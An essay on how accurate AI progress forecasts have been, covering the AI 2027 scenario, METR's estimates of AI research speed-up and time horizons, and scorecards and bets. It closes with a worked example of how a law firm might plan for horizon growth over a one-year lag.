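In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development so much that it far surpasses people by the end of 2027. Early in 2026 they judged that measurable progress in 2025 had been about two thirds as fast as they had predicted. METR then published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with most of the key evidence removed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the "intelligence explosion", his term for this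 runaway progress, now seems likely in 2027 "after all".

People still disagree about how accurate the scenario has been. thezvi says a twofold speed-up in AI research is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, while Naam says the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, because AI might greatly speed up research by doing thousands of small jobs while people still handle the long ones. But in the scenario AI takes over the long jobs too, so if Naam's figure is correct, the forecast has a serious failure.

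In *Quickly, There's No Time*, one of the latest forecasts, the blogger Zvi thinks it is somewhat less than 50% likely that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027. If nobody acts to slow progress, he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Carlini, the Anthropic researcher whose agents wrote the C compiler, describes making the opposite error of underestimating language models. Until about 2021 he thought they were fun toys with no practical use. Google's PaLM, a model that could explain jokes, didn't change his mind. He also thought a system trained to predict the next word would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. By March 2025 language models had become extremely useful in his own work.

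He still expected something to stop LLMs from improving exponentially, but admitted he had no idea what. He asked sceptics who believe in a fundamental limit to name it in advance, and to say they were wrong if a model passes it. His own forecast was deliberately broad. He wouldn't be surprised if models outperformed experts at most or all intellectual work within three to five years, or if five years brought only cheaper and somewhat better models. This range may honestly reflect what he knew, but only a very unusual result would prove him wrong.

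He also mentioned two signs that progress might be slowing. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then its newest model, was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, and Anthropic still hadn't released the large model it had planned for late 2024. Both observations were reasonable, but by November Opus 4.5 had a time horizon about five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already available when he wrote.

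People who follow AI closely have also underestimated it. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR estimates a factor of about 2 at Anthropic. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3.

In these examples, the overoptimistic forecasts were mostly about jobs, whole industries or AI that could do everything, and the overcautious ones were mostly about what models could do or how fast they would improve. That fits the company records, in which programmers wrote far more code but released only a little more software. But people remember forecasts that went badly wrong, so a few famous ones can't show how often optimistic or cautious forecasts are wrong.

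### Bets and scorecards

It would be better to judge people on lists of predictions that they wrote down in advance. In January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He reviews them every January and plans to continue until 2050. For many of them, he named a year before which the event wouldn't happen. This format is useful for a sceptic because an earlier success would prove the prediction wrong. Brooks grades himself, but readers can check his grades against the published list.

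A bet gives both people a reason to agree on the terms. In 2010 Lee and his friend Ryan Avent bet on the future of self-driving cars, and Lee won in March 2026. That result took sixteen years, whereas shorter-term forecasts, such as those of the next model's time horizon, let people check their accuracy more often.

### When acting takes a year

Many decisions take effect long after someone makes them. A law firm might need a year to choose a system, train its staff and change how it checks contracts. If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months and acting takes $L$ months, the horizon will have grown by a factor of

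$$2^{L/d}$$

by the time the action takes effect. With $L=12$ and $d=4$, that is $2^3=8$. A firm that decides on the basis of models with a two-hour horizon will be working with models that have a 16-hour horizon, provided the trend holds.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's figures from January 2026 give very different rates for different periods.

| Assumption | Growth in the horizon over 12 months |
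|---|---|
| No change | 1 |
| Doubling every 196 days (since 2019) | 3.6 times |
| Doubling every 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9 times |
| Doubling every 4 months | 8 times |
| Doubling every 89 days (since 2024) | 17 times |

A horizon that is eight times as long doesn't make a model eight times as useful. The table below shows how much more often a model would succeed at the same task, estimated from METR's curve with an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

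| Success rate now | Success rate when the horizon is 8 times as long |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 86% |

In a year, models would still usually fail at tasks they almost always fail at today. The firm would gain most from planning ahead for tasks that models already complete about a fifth to half of the time. Even these estimates may be too high, because success rates would rise more slowly for a model like Opus 4.5, whose 80% horizon was less than a tenth as long as its 50% horizon.

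The trend could also stop. Carlini compares AI with the American space programme, whose share of the federal budget grew about 40-fold in seven years. The share then fell by half within a few years, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, though someone extrapolating from the earlier growth might have expected a base there. Progress in AI has also depended on rapidly rising spending.

The consequences of a wrong forecast matter as much as the forecast itself. Radiologists take about a decade to train, so a country that had stopped training them in 2016, as Hinton advised, would be short of them now and couldn't quickly train more. The law firm can be more flexible. It could start preparing now, test new models on its own contracts every three months, and delay the expensive steps until a model does well enough.
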